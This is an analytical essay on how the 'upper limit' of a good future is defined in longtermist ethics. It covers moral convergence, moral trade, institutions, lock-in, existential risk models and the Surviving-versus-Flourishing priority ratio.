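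The strength of this argument depends on how much value each disagreement removes. Say there are 20 open questions, and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. They have a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20. But if each disagreement removes 5% of the remaining value, a future built to one person's design still achieves about 90% of the other's ceiling on average. If each removes 90%, it achieves about 15%. Moorhouse and MacAskill start from the premise that mostly-great futures are a narrow target, which implies that disagreements remove a large share of the value. Someone who rejects that premise can accept everything they say about free parameters and still expect such a future to achieve a high fraction of the other person's ceiling.

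Critics have offered two antirealist replies. The first is that everyone is drawn to some mental states and repelled by others, which gives reflection a natural target. But many people value intense exercise and sad films, which can involve feelings they would avoid elsewhere. The second is that after reflecting, people will want others' wishes to be fulfilled, especially the wishes of those who are like them today. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this would help, but compare the prediction to a six-year-old's confidence that she and her classmate will be best friends forever. The analogy supports doubt about whose wishes a person will care about after reflection, but it is a weaker objection to the possibility that people will come to care about everyone's.

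In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notices that some thinking about AI risk has a momentum towards distrusting more and more agents, including other humans, to optimise the universe according to the values they would have on reflection. Free parameters add to that momentum, because if a small difference in values means losing nearly everything, almost any other person's ideal future is close to worthless by one's own standard, however kind that person is.

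Moorhouse and MacAskill think that either almost nobody converges, or something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, leads very different minds to converge. They think it unlikely that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, because shared human preferences seem to them too weak to settle so many open questions.

The ceiling could differ between these two cases. MacAskill expects his reflective preferences to be more concerned with value on a cosmic scale if minds broadly converge, and closer to common sense if they don't. For someone like him, the worst combination, in which nobody converges and the ceiling is still cosmic, may be less likely than it seems. Without convergence, his standard might resemble the bounded view in the table, and a modest future could score well. An estimate that uses the same linear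 ceiling for every scenario would not account for this.

### Better advice, abundance and patience

The optimistic case begins with better reasoning about ethics. Bostrom once compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. AI advisers could reason about ethics better than any human, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that each person might run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. Many moral disputes are really disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and good advice could settle that disagreement.

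But advice only helps people who want it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying a birthday present for their partner but suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer see any reason to favour the partner over a stranger. Few people in that position would give the money to a stranger instead. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken.

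*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes further, arguing that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions, rather than just advise on them, once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. They would be built so that moral arguments sometimes change their priorities. This would bypass people's reluctance to reflect, but free parameters would remain, since the builders would still have to decide which arguments should change the AIs' priorities, and by how much.

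A second reason for optimism is wealth. People's selfish wants tend to run out faster than their altruistic ones, which economists can represent with a formula such as

**U = 100,000 × ln(x) + y**

where *x* is yearly spending on oneself, *y* is yearly spending on others and both are in dollars. The logarithm makes each extra dollar of selfish spending worth less than the last, and at $100,000 a dollar spent on others becomes equally valuable. A person with that income spends all of it on herself. With a million dollars she gives away 90%, and with a billion she gives away 99.99%. Even a weak wish to do good could eventually direct most of her resources.

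The conclusion depends on selfish wants running out, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think they might not. Some people might want a thousand more blissful copies of themselves, galaxies as collectors' items, or more monuments than a rival has. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is around 6% of the income they would earn at a 5% return. Donations may be 20% to 50% of what billionaires spend, which is less discouraging than the 6% figure alone. Neither figure measures whether donors are trying to find out what is best.

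Patience might also favour altruists, who have reason to save more and perhaps to have more children. If patient people start with 1% of the world's wealth and theirs grows at 3% a year while everyone else's grows at 2%, they will own half of it after about 470 years. That is a short time compared with the whole future, but too long to help if people make the most important decisions this century. Patient people can also use their wealth for bad causes or their own pleasure.

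People might also reach a near-best future by accident. If anyone can recognise the value of an experience by having it, people who each seek a better life for themselves may all find the same good experiences, and the total value could come close to the best possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this idea, but they worry that the best experiences may be so alien that people today couldn't have them and remain themselves, and that self-interest gives people no reason to create other minds that could.

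These arguments persuade them that people will spend a larger share of resources altruistically than they do now. They don't think most people will converge, and have more hope for trade between a minority who do and everyone else.

### Does idealized reflection have a single result?

If the upper limit is whatever people would favour after reflection, that reflection must have a definite result, even if nobody ever carries it out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) made one of the most detailed attempts to define such a result. He wanted a superintelligent AI to start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had matured further together.

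Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is in there. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. In harder cases, the extrapolation moves further from the actual Fred. If he decides to murder Steve out of hatred but wishes he were someone who didn't hate, Yudkowsky gives priority to the wish. Extrapolating what Fred wants now requires choosing between two of his attitudes, and a fact like the diamond's location can't settle that choice.

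Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation of a person's wishes can become unreliable. "Spread" means it has several likely results, or an unpredictable one. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the matter open, ask a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

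That is sensible advice for a machine about to act on the world, but an evaluator who needs an upper limit can't leave the best future unspecified. Yudkowsky's original rules also require more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to rule such a range out. His example is a distant future self with an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. Under the same rules, extrapolation could rule out many bad futures long before it identified the best one, which the evaluator needs to set the upper limit.

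He also admitted that the starting definition might matter. Different reasonable definitions might lead to the same final standard, or each might lead to a different one that is right by its own criteria. He thought it unlikely that everyone would arrive at one grand theory of morality, and expected people to have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

Ord (2020) would have actual people work out which kind of future is best. In passages of *The Precipice* quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), he imagines them doing this in a "Long Reflection", which would begin once humanity had made itself safe from existential catastrophe. The ultimate aim would be a final answer, and he guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on this before making major irreversible changes.

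Ord allows for three answers. Ideally, people would find the moral truth. If there isn't one, they would look for the answer that ideal reflection would converge on. If that fails too, they would choose the future that best reconciles the remaining views, and the ceiling would then be a compromise. Suppose the stars are divided equally between two linear views that have nothing in common. The result reaches 50% of the ceiling set by either view, but 100% if the ceiling is the best available compromise. Both percentages are correct, so an estimate is ambiguous without a stated ceiling.

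*Reading List Preview* also questions who would take part. People who enjoy reflecting might conclude that anyone who disagrees hasn't reflected enough, and so leave out the values of less reflective people. Ord compares the Long Reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people played no part. That may be acceptable for a cultural movement, but anyone using a standard meant to represent humanity's ideal needs to explain why a minority's conclusions count as everyone's.

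A long reflection would have to establish which futures are feasible as well as which are best, as Human Progress' *Heinlein's Wager Against Nihilism Toward Moral Discovery* points out. Until then, both the list of futures and the value of each are provisional. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that we don't know enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it. We can still estimate that the future would capture a low fraction of the possible value, just as someone can know that few combinations open a lock without knowing any of them. But the estimate rests on general arguments about how rare the best futures are, since nobody can inspect one.

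Carlsmith raised a deeper worry in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values, which Moorhouse and MacAskill cite. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world contains patterns of light bouncing between microscopic machines. The patterns are probably not conscious, and it can't explain their appeal, except to say that it is a little like happiness. It says that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. This being may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't see, or the changes that produced it may have corrupted its values. A moral realist can say that one of these is true, but someone who thinks idealized attitudes are what make things valuable must first explain which ways of changing a person count as idealizing.

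Carlsmith considers three ways to choose, and finds problems with each:

- The process could simply give the person all the relevant information. But the order in which she learns things might affect where she ends up, and information alone doesn't tell her how to resolve a conflict between two things she values for their own sake.
- The person's present attitudes could settle how she should reflect. But she may be torn about that too, and this option leaves no room for her to be wrong about it.
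- Her idealized self could choose the process. But this is circular, and a person whom someone had brainwashed into valuing only paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

Wherever the process stops, it seems possible to improve on it. For example, if ten copies of a person were to think for a thousand years, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years might do better.

Carlsmith takes seriously the reply that different processes might converge. Even if they don't, "what I would value on reflection" could be useful without a precise boundary, as the word "bald" is. He doubts that any plausible idealized version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks. He is inclined to treat idealized selves as advisers. A person can learn from them but still has to choose whether to follow them, and that choice partly creates her values instead of discovering them.

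Vagueness is harmless when every candidate gives roughly the same answer, as with the bricks, but it matters more when setting an upper limit. Suppose one order of reading would lead a person to the linear view in the table, another would lead her to the bounded view, and she would endorse whichever she reached. A civilisation that fills the Milky Way achieves a ten-billionth of the possible value on the linear view and nearly all of it on the bounded view. Both of her idealized selves would prefer that civilisation to extinction or a world of brick-eaters, but her standard doesn't determine what percentage of the possible value it achieves until she chooses between the two views.

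## How much of the upper limit could real institutions reach?

Bad institutions can lower or raise the fraction of achievable value, depending on whether the calculation treats them as limits on what is achievable. Suppose the best future would be worth 100 and the expected value is 40. A world government then permanently bans settlement beyond the solar system, so the best future still possible is worth 25 and the expected value is 20. The fraction falls from 40% to 20% if the upper limit stays at 100, but rises to 80% if the upper limit becomes 25.

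| Treatment of the ban | Expected value | Ceiling | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Ban as a failure to use what was possible | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Ban as a limit on what is possible | 20 | 25 | 80% |

The ban halves the expected value in both of the last two rows, but someone who treats the ban as a limit would report that humanity's score has doubled.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that liberalism, by which they mean market economies under democratic government, is the best system for the far future. They allow that it might achieve only 10% of the value that is physically possible, but would still call it optimal if no other institutions could do as well. Liberalism's score would then depend on the choice of upper limit. It would be 10% of what physics allows, but 100% of what the best available institutions could achieve.

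People can change institutions, unlike physical laws, so anyone who treats an institution as a limit needs to explain why nobody could change it. It is easy to misjudge whether an institution can change. To show how well liberal institutions adapt, Goldstein and Salib give the example of Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industry pushed wages down and concentrated wealth but didn't foresee that democracies would respond with the welfare state. The example also suggests that a ceiling based on today's institutions will probably be too low.

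### Moral trade

Trade might bring the future close to the upper limit even if people never agree about what is best. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money. In moral trade, people make such exchanges to improve the world by their own standards. For example, someone who cares about recycling might agree to stop littering if a neighbour who hates litter agrees to recycle.

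In Moorhouse and MacAskill's largest example, most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants to maximise total welfare. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, and both get nearly everything they want. To illustrate this with the earlier bounded and linear views of the value of stars, suppose the bounded group cares only about stars in the Milky Way. If the two groups divide every galaxy equally, the bounded group achieves 99.3% of its ideal and the linear group 50%. If the bounded group instead trades its share of the other galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way, it achieves 99.995% and the linear group almost exactly 100%.

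Even a small linear group could probably make this trade, because the other side has so little use for distant galaxies. Groups could also trade because they differ in how soon they want resources or how much risk they accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to help by finding good bargains, making them easier to reach and enforcing contracts between parties who don't trust each other.

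Trade works much less well between two groups with linear views who want the same stars for different purposes. If one group wants to fill the universe with bliss and the other with wisdom, then whenever a star changes hands, one side gains as much as the other loses. They could instead create beings who are both blissful and wise. If the groups began with half the stars each, and such a society achieved 90% of what was possible on each view, both would go from 50% to 90%. If it achieved only 40%, they would do better to keep their own stars.

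Even a perfect compromise of this kind can only double the value for two equal groups. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor point out in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) that a hundredfold gain would require an outcome close to ideal by a hundred different standards at once. Similar views may be harder to combine than dissimilar ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both value worship but worship different gods. They might each gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with each other.

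Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument treats the total as fixed. If one civilisation specialised in propulsion and another in computing, both could benefit by reaching more galaxies before the expansion of space carried those galaxies out of reach. They could also share inventions that make better use of each star. But a ceiling based on the best possible technology already includes these gains. If two rival groups each had half the stars and used them inefficiently, sharing technology could raise each group from, say, 20% to 50% of its ceiling. To get above 50%, they would still need a compromise that served both views.

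It therefore matters how many resources supporters of the correct view control before trade begins. Linear views are rare today, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think altruists are unusually likely to hold them. But wealth and reflection could lead many other people to adopt linear goals, including selfish ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that the relevant altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is such an altruist, so is one in 100 of those competing for distant galaxies, and with equal resources the altruists would get 1% of these galaxies. To get a tenth, they would have to make up one in 100 of the whole population.

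### Goods that everyone values a little

People with rival linear goals can gain much more if they also share a weaker goal. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values simulations of herself 1,000 times as much as a good that everyone values, such as new civilisations of flourishing people, and does not value simulations of anyone else. If she acts alone, she fills her galaxy with simulations of herself, which is worth 1,000 to her. If all million owners agree to produce the shared good instead, each galaxy is worth 1 to her, but the total is worth 1 million, which makes her 1,000 times better off.

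The best future for her would fill all million galaxies with her simulations and be worth a billion, so the agreement raises her score only from 0.0001% to 0.1%. If only the shared good counts, it raises the score from 0% to 100%.

Such agreements are difficult because everyone would prefer the others to pay. Governments have usually solved this problem with taxes. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor at first hoped that voluntary contracts would work in a future with better technology, but found it surprisingly hard to prevent free-riding. For example, people might alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to contribute. The best arrangement they found spreads power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for.

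Their result also depends on how people divide their spending. If some people devote a fixed share of their resources to each kind of good whatever it costs, coordination would make the shared good cheaper for them without leading them to spend more on it. Coordination also wouldn't help if people ended up with no values in common.

### Who has power, and what they can forbid

Trade can't serve the correct moral view if nobody with power holds it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model to estimate how many people would need to share power. "Bodhisattvas" are strongly motivated to pursue the correct values, "rivals" have incompatible linear goals, and "easygoers" are satisfied with nearby galaxies. The easygoers leave the distant galaxies to the other two groups, so the fraction of value achieved is

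**fraction = B ÷ (B + R)**

where *B* is the number of bodhisattvas and *R* the number of rivals. If each group makes up one person in 10,000, the expected fraction is:

| People with power | Expected fraction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

A small group will probably contain no bodhisattvas. In a large group, the fraction levels off at the bodhisattvas' share of bodhisattvas and rivals combined, which would be 1% if rivals were 99 times as common.

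The Forethought essay on moral diversity puts the best number of powerholders at roughly 10,000 to a million, after allowing for other benefits and the risk that one person destroys everything. The estimate is very uncertain. The essay's range for the share of people who are bodhisattvas runs from one in four to one in a million. It also assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do, although a group that seized power together would probably be much more alike.

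Goldstein and Salib are less worried about an unequal start. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Markets move resources to people who can make better use of them, and governments can break up monopolies. Goldstein and Salib therefore favour clear private property rights in space, and think even letting people keep what they claim first may work better than common ownership.

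In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Some would trade or give away their systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. If two groups want the same stars for incompatible uses, and each group values every star the same, a 99-to-1 division is as efficient as an equal one. A perfectly efficient market could therefore reach only 1% of the upper limit, if the group with the correct view of what is valuable got the smaller share.

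Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that democracy can also lose value, because a majority could ban something it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. In the earlier example, the majority might forbid the minority to settle other galaxies even though the majority has no plans for them. Goldstein and Salib would protect minorities with constitutional rights and with voting rules that limit majority power, as the United States Senate does. They also point out that AI voters would be cheap to create and easy to design. If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could win elections.

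The timing of a bargain also matters. People who still lack ordinary comforts may accept those in exchange for their claims on distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that once people are very rich, they will want more of everything that remains, which makes them harder to satisfy. Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion, and if people carried out even a small share of their threats, the damage could offset much of the value that trade creates.

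### Early lock-in and competition that nobody steers

A good bargaining system is no use if someone has already settled the outcome. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as locked in when its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before some point and becomes much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature doesn't have to stay the same. A country that wins a struggle for world power might change its government many times, but its victory could still settle much of what follows.

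Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could allow institutions to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. MacAskill describes how a dominant government might do this. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control over the police and army, and keep copies of it in many places. The government could reload the original to check that later versions were still loyal after they had learned and changed. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

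Other technologies would remove the usual causes of political change. Rulers might live forever, or design their successors and subjects to agree with them. Rulers wouldn't need permanent control from the start, because a government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

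Goldstein and Salib object that the argument for lock-in assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which has never existed. Elections, separation of powers and individual rights are meant to prevent one from emerging. They also doubt that many competing groups would agree to create one, because contracts and ordinary laws would let them make commitments that are easier to change. Their objection is strongest against a worldwide constitution. But MacAskill argues that countries could lock in their own institutions separately, or sign permanent treaties that AGIs enforce, without any country dominating the world.

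The opposite danger is that nobody controls the outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that evolutionary forces, rather than deliberate choice, could determine the long-term future. Even if nearly everyone shared a moral view, they might fail to bring about what they wanted. For example, civilisations that spent resources on flourishing might lose ground to those that spent everything on expansion.

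A related worry is that AI will do most work better than people, and that the economy, culture and government will gradually stop serving human interests. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand redistribution before that happens. If people receive enough of the income from AI, they will remain the main customers, and businesses will still have to produce what they want. This is plausible as long as voters can remove a government, but it doesn't explain how a democracy would keep up with a faster-growing rival that gave its citizens less.

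### Viatopia

A viatopia, MacAskill's term for a society on track for a near-best future, would avoid these obstacles without having to know what that future looks like. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he compares reaching this stage to climbing to high ground when lost in the wilderness. His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade. People should also be able to keep many options open, reflect on their values and let better arguments win over time. One possible example is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals and people are free to leave them.

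His formal definition requires an expected value of at least 50% of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 56% chance of achieving 90% of that value, and otherwise nothing, would just qualify. A society certain to stay at 55% forever would also qualify, although it would never come near the best future.

The best feasible outcome is again set at the 99.99th percentile, judged from today, so later institutions can't qualify as a viatopia by lowering their own ceiling. In the opening example, the society that banned settlement scores 20% against the original ceiling and isn't a viatopia. Against the new ceiling, it would score 80% and easily qualify.

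Goldstein and Salib think using the threshold could lead people to choose the wrong strategy. They imagine a small, well-meaning group staging a coup that ends democracy. The coup has a 20% chance of producing a society with an expected value of 50% of the physical maximum, and otherwise produces nothing. Liberal institutions would certainly produce 45% of the maximum. The coup's expected value is 10% of the maximum, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia.

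This is a good reason not to maximise the chance of crossing a threshold. But the example measures outcomes against the physical maximum, whereas MacAskill uses a percentile. If the best feasible outcome were worth 80% of the physical maximum, the liberal society would score 45 ÷ 80, or 56%, and would already be a viatopia. MacAskill also counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome, so someone who thinks a coup spoils whatever follows could deny that the illiberal plan leads to a near-best future.

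The "long reflection", which Ord proposed and MacAskill has promoted, is one possible viatopia. Goldstein and Salib fear that it would require illiberal controls. With 3% annual growth, the economy would be more than 350 times larger after 200 years, so finishing the reflection before such changes would require stopping growth. MacAskill now thinks superintelligence could greatly shorten the reflection, which would reduce the conflict with growth.

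### Lasting safety as an institutional assumption

A society also has to survive long enough to benefit from good institutions. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord to show how much depends on this. Every century is worth *v*, and each one carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *i* times, so the expected value of the future is

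**V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r**

The expected value of the whole future is only 4*v*, or four centuries of civilisation, if the risk is 20% per century, and 99*v* if it is 1%. If the ceiling is a billion years of civilisation, or 10 million centuries at the same value, those expected values are 0.00004% and 0.001% of the ceiling. The risk would have to be about one in six million per century for the expected value to reach half the ceiling.

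Higher values in later centuries don't help much if the risk stays high. If the second century were worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, the future would be worth 20*v* at a 20% risk. The accounting choice applies here too, because someone who thought no civilisation could ever reduce the risk below 20% might set the ceiling at 4*v* and report that humanity will capture 100% of it.

Thorstad also considers the "time of perils", the idea that risk is high now but will soon be much lower. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, the future is worth 641*v*. That value falls to 111*v* if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to about 4*v* if it lasts fifty. An optimistic forecast therefore depends on institutions becoming safe quickly and remaining safe.

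Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown why risk would fall so far. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad asks how wisdom would reduce risk by that much. For example, if the world united, a government that had represented 5% of the world's population would have only 20 times as many people to protect, and Thorstad thinks a much larger change would be needed. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed economic argument that as societies grow richer, they care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the greatest dangers come from new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.

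MacAskill responds to worries about later risk by arguing that it reduces the value of Surviving and Flourishing equally, so the comparison between them doesn't change. But later risk still lowers the expected fraction of achievable value, as in the earlier example where that fraction fell from 8% to 4%.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the lock-in paper, answers the worry more directly by arguing that extinction risk may approach zero within a few centuries. Wealth and technology could protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases. AI systems could enforce bans on dangerous weapons for billions of years. Shulman thinks the chance of reaching such a stable state is more than 50%.

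Even a small chance of lasting safety would greatly raise the expected value in the simple model. Suppose the risk is equally likely to stay at 20% forever or to fall immediately to one in a billion per century. Averaging the values of the two futures gives about 5 million *v*, half of the billion-year ceiling, because nearly all the value comes from the safe one. Putting the average risk of about 10% into the formula would give only 9*v*. With a 1% chance of safety, averaging the two futures would still give about 100,000*v*. To keep the expected value near 4*v*, Thorstad would need to show that lasting safety is extremely unlikely, which is harder than showing that the arguments for it are incomplete.

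Settling space might also reduce the risk. If ten settlements each independently had a 20% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. But a war or a hostile AI could threaten many settlements at once. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that great distances could make weapons hard to deliver, or at least give the targets time to prepare. It also quotes a warning that beams from giant lasers could cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. Settlements around different stars would be safer from such weapons, but Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* points out that distance makes central government much harder. Spreading out for safety would therefore make it harder to enforce the contracts and property rights that moral trade requires.

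## Does the choice of upper limit change what should be done?

MacAskill also uses his estimates to set priorities. With Surviving (S) at 80% and Flourishing (F) at 10%, he calls the failure to flourish 36 times as large a problem as the failure to survive. F is a fraction of the ceiling, so a higher ceiling gives a lower F and a ratio above 36. It's less obvious that someone who picks a higher ceiling should act differently.

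### Where the number 36 comes from

At 80% and 10%, the future's expected value is 8% of the ceiling. Ending all risk of existential catastrophe this century would raise S to 100% and the expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Turning every surviving future into a best feasible one would raise F to 100% and the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. In general:

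**ratio = [S ÷ (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) ÷ F]**

S ÷ (1 − S) is the odds of survival, here 4 to 1. (1 − F) ÷ F is the ratio of the value that surviving futures miss to the value they achieve, here 9 to 1.

| S | F | Gain from ending existential risk | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 points | 64 points | 16 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
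| 80% | 1% | 0.2 points | 79.2 points | 396 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | 45 points | 9 |

MacAskill and Trammell set out the S × F model in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), where they compare a 1% reduction in each problem. This gives the same ratio as solving each problem completely, because both gains are a hundredth as large. The ratios in their table run from 1.9, with S at 65% and F at 50%, to 9,801, with S at 99% and F at 1%. The gains listed in the last row (0.0001 and 0.9801) are for solving each problem completely, so both are 100 times too large for a 1% reduction, but the ratio is still right.

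Equal changes in percentage points give a smaller ratio, S ÷ F. An extra point of F adds 0.8% of the ceiling and an extra point of S adds 0.1%, so the ratio is 8. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the proportional version because it fits a common method of ranking problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability.

### Is survival close to its maximum?

When Forethought announced the series on the EA Forum in August 2025, Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, replied that it was "wildly too optimistic" to treat survival as close to its maximum. He thinks nobody who looks closely at the problem of controlling AI far smarter than people can put the chance of disaster below 10%. Ben West answered that MacAskill's own example has a 20% chance of disaster, and that MacAskill claims only that S is closer to its maximum than F is.

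The formula supports West. The ratio is above 1 whenever S is greater than F, so with F at 10%, flourishing is the larger problem unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 90%. But the ratio falls quickly as catastrophe becomes more likely, to 2.25 if S is 20% and about 0.5 if S is 5%. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

Optimism about survival also has a large effect on the ratio. The announcement cites a 1% chance of extinction this century from a survey of skilled forecasters, about 4% from the prediction site Metaculus, and Ord's 16% for all existential catastrophes. Using these as the chance of not surviving, with F at 10%, gives ratios of 891, 216 and 47. The two lower estimates cover only extinction, so they probably make S too high. In the discussion, Will Aldred, who has worked full-time in forecasting, warned against trusting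 such long-range predictions. He quoted another forecaster's point that questions about the distant future offer no quick feedback to learn from.

Herd's main evidence was that people become more pessimistic the longer they think about AI risk. Arepo replied that people who reject the arguments have little reason to publicise their views, so the visible experts are a biased sample. Herd conceded that he had no study to cite.

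Another reader, JackM, objected that surviving this century isn't enough if humanity dies out in the next one. MacAskill replied that later risk lowers the value of S and F equally. This is correct for the comparison he makes, but the ratio changes if survival includes the later risk. In the earlier example, humanity has an even chance of surviving later centuries, and the expected value is 4% of the ceiling. Ending this century's risk would add 1 percentage point, ending all risk would add 6, and full flourishing would add 36. Flourishing is therefore 36 times as large a problem as near-term survival, but only 6 times as large as survival in general.

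The formula also assumes that raising S saves futures of average quality. MacAskill and Trammell doubt this, because a world that needs saving is probably doing badly in other ways. In their earlier example of a well-run and a badly run world, 95% of the preventable catastrophes are in the badly run one. The futures saved are therefore worth 1.9% of the ceiling on average, instead of 10%, and the ratio rises from 36 to about 185.

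Larks, a forum user, suggested that the correlation could go the other way. Competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, but it has also driven much of human progress. If the world with 19% Flourishing had the 38% risk, and the world with 1% had the 2% risk, the ratio would be about 20. MacAskill replied that competition may matter less for progress after advanced AI, though he called his view tentative. Reversing the correlation changes the ratio by a factor of about nine, and there is little evidence about the correlation's direction.

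### What a higher ceiling leaves unchanged

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 units of value and the average surviving future is worth 100. A safety project would raise S from 80% to 81%. An institutional project would raise the value of the average surviving future to 102. Someone then argues that the ceiling should be 2,000, without changing any belief about what is likely to happen.

| | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 2,000 |
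|---|---|---|
| F | 10% | 5% |
| Value added by the safety project | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in F from the institutional project | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Value added by the institutional project | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Value of one percentage point of F | 8 | 16 |
| Size of non-flourishing relative to non-survival | 36 | 76 |

Each project adds as much value as before, so the institutional project is still better. For anyone who maximises expected value, dividing every value by the same positive number can't change which option is best.

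The choice of upper limit does change what statements about percentage points mean. If the ceiling is twice as high, "A million dollars could raise Flourishing by 0.1 points" describes twice as much good. Two people who agree on that sentence but use different ceilings disagree about how much the money would achieve, perhaps without noticing.

The same confusion can affect comparisons of whole problems. The institutional project closes 2 units of a 900-unit shortfall in the first column (0.22%) and 2 units of a 1,900-unit shortfall in the second (0.11%). The problem's scale is 2.1 times larger in the second column, but its tractability, the share the project solves, is lower by the same factor, so the priority of the work stays the same.

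In practice, people often estimate tractability without reference to a ceiling. MacAskill and Trammell put the scale of non-flourishing at about 100 times that of non-survival. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and that these two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, their estimates make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival, although they conclude only that its priority is at least in the same range. The factor of 100 comes entirely from scale, which depends on the ceiling.

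They also expect most problems that seem solvable to differ in tractability by at most a factor of about 100. That may be a good rule for problems of a fixed size, but if a new argument about digital minds made the ceiling a million times higher, the share of the problem that the institutional project would solve would be about a million times smaller. Keeping the old estimate of tractability would make flourishing look 40 million times as important as survival, even though no project had become more useful.

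MacAskill and Trammell's case for neglectedness depends much less on the upper limit. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. MacAskill and Trammell see no similar demand for goals such as using distant galaxies well. Rohin Shah objected in the forum discussion that people often fail to act on strong interests when doing so takes foresight. He gave the example of ageing, which kills nearly everyone but gets less money than local sports teams. If he is right, work on survival may stay neglected even though people value survival highly.

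Learning that a better future is possible can change what people should do, unlike choosing a new denominator. If researchers discovered a way to reach a future worth 10,000, a project that raised its probability by 0.1 percentage points would add about 10 units. That is more than either project in the table would add, so people would have a reason to switch to it. If nobody could change the probability of that future, discovering it would raise the upper limit without giving anyone a reason to switch.

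### When a higher ceiling turns survival into catastrophe

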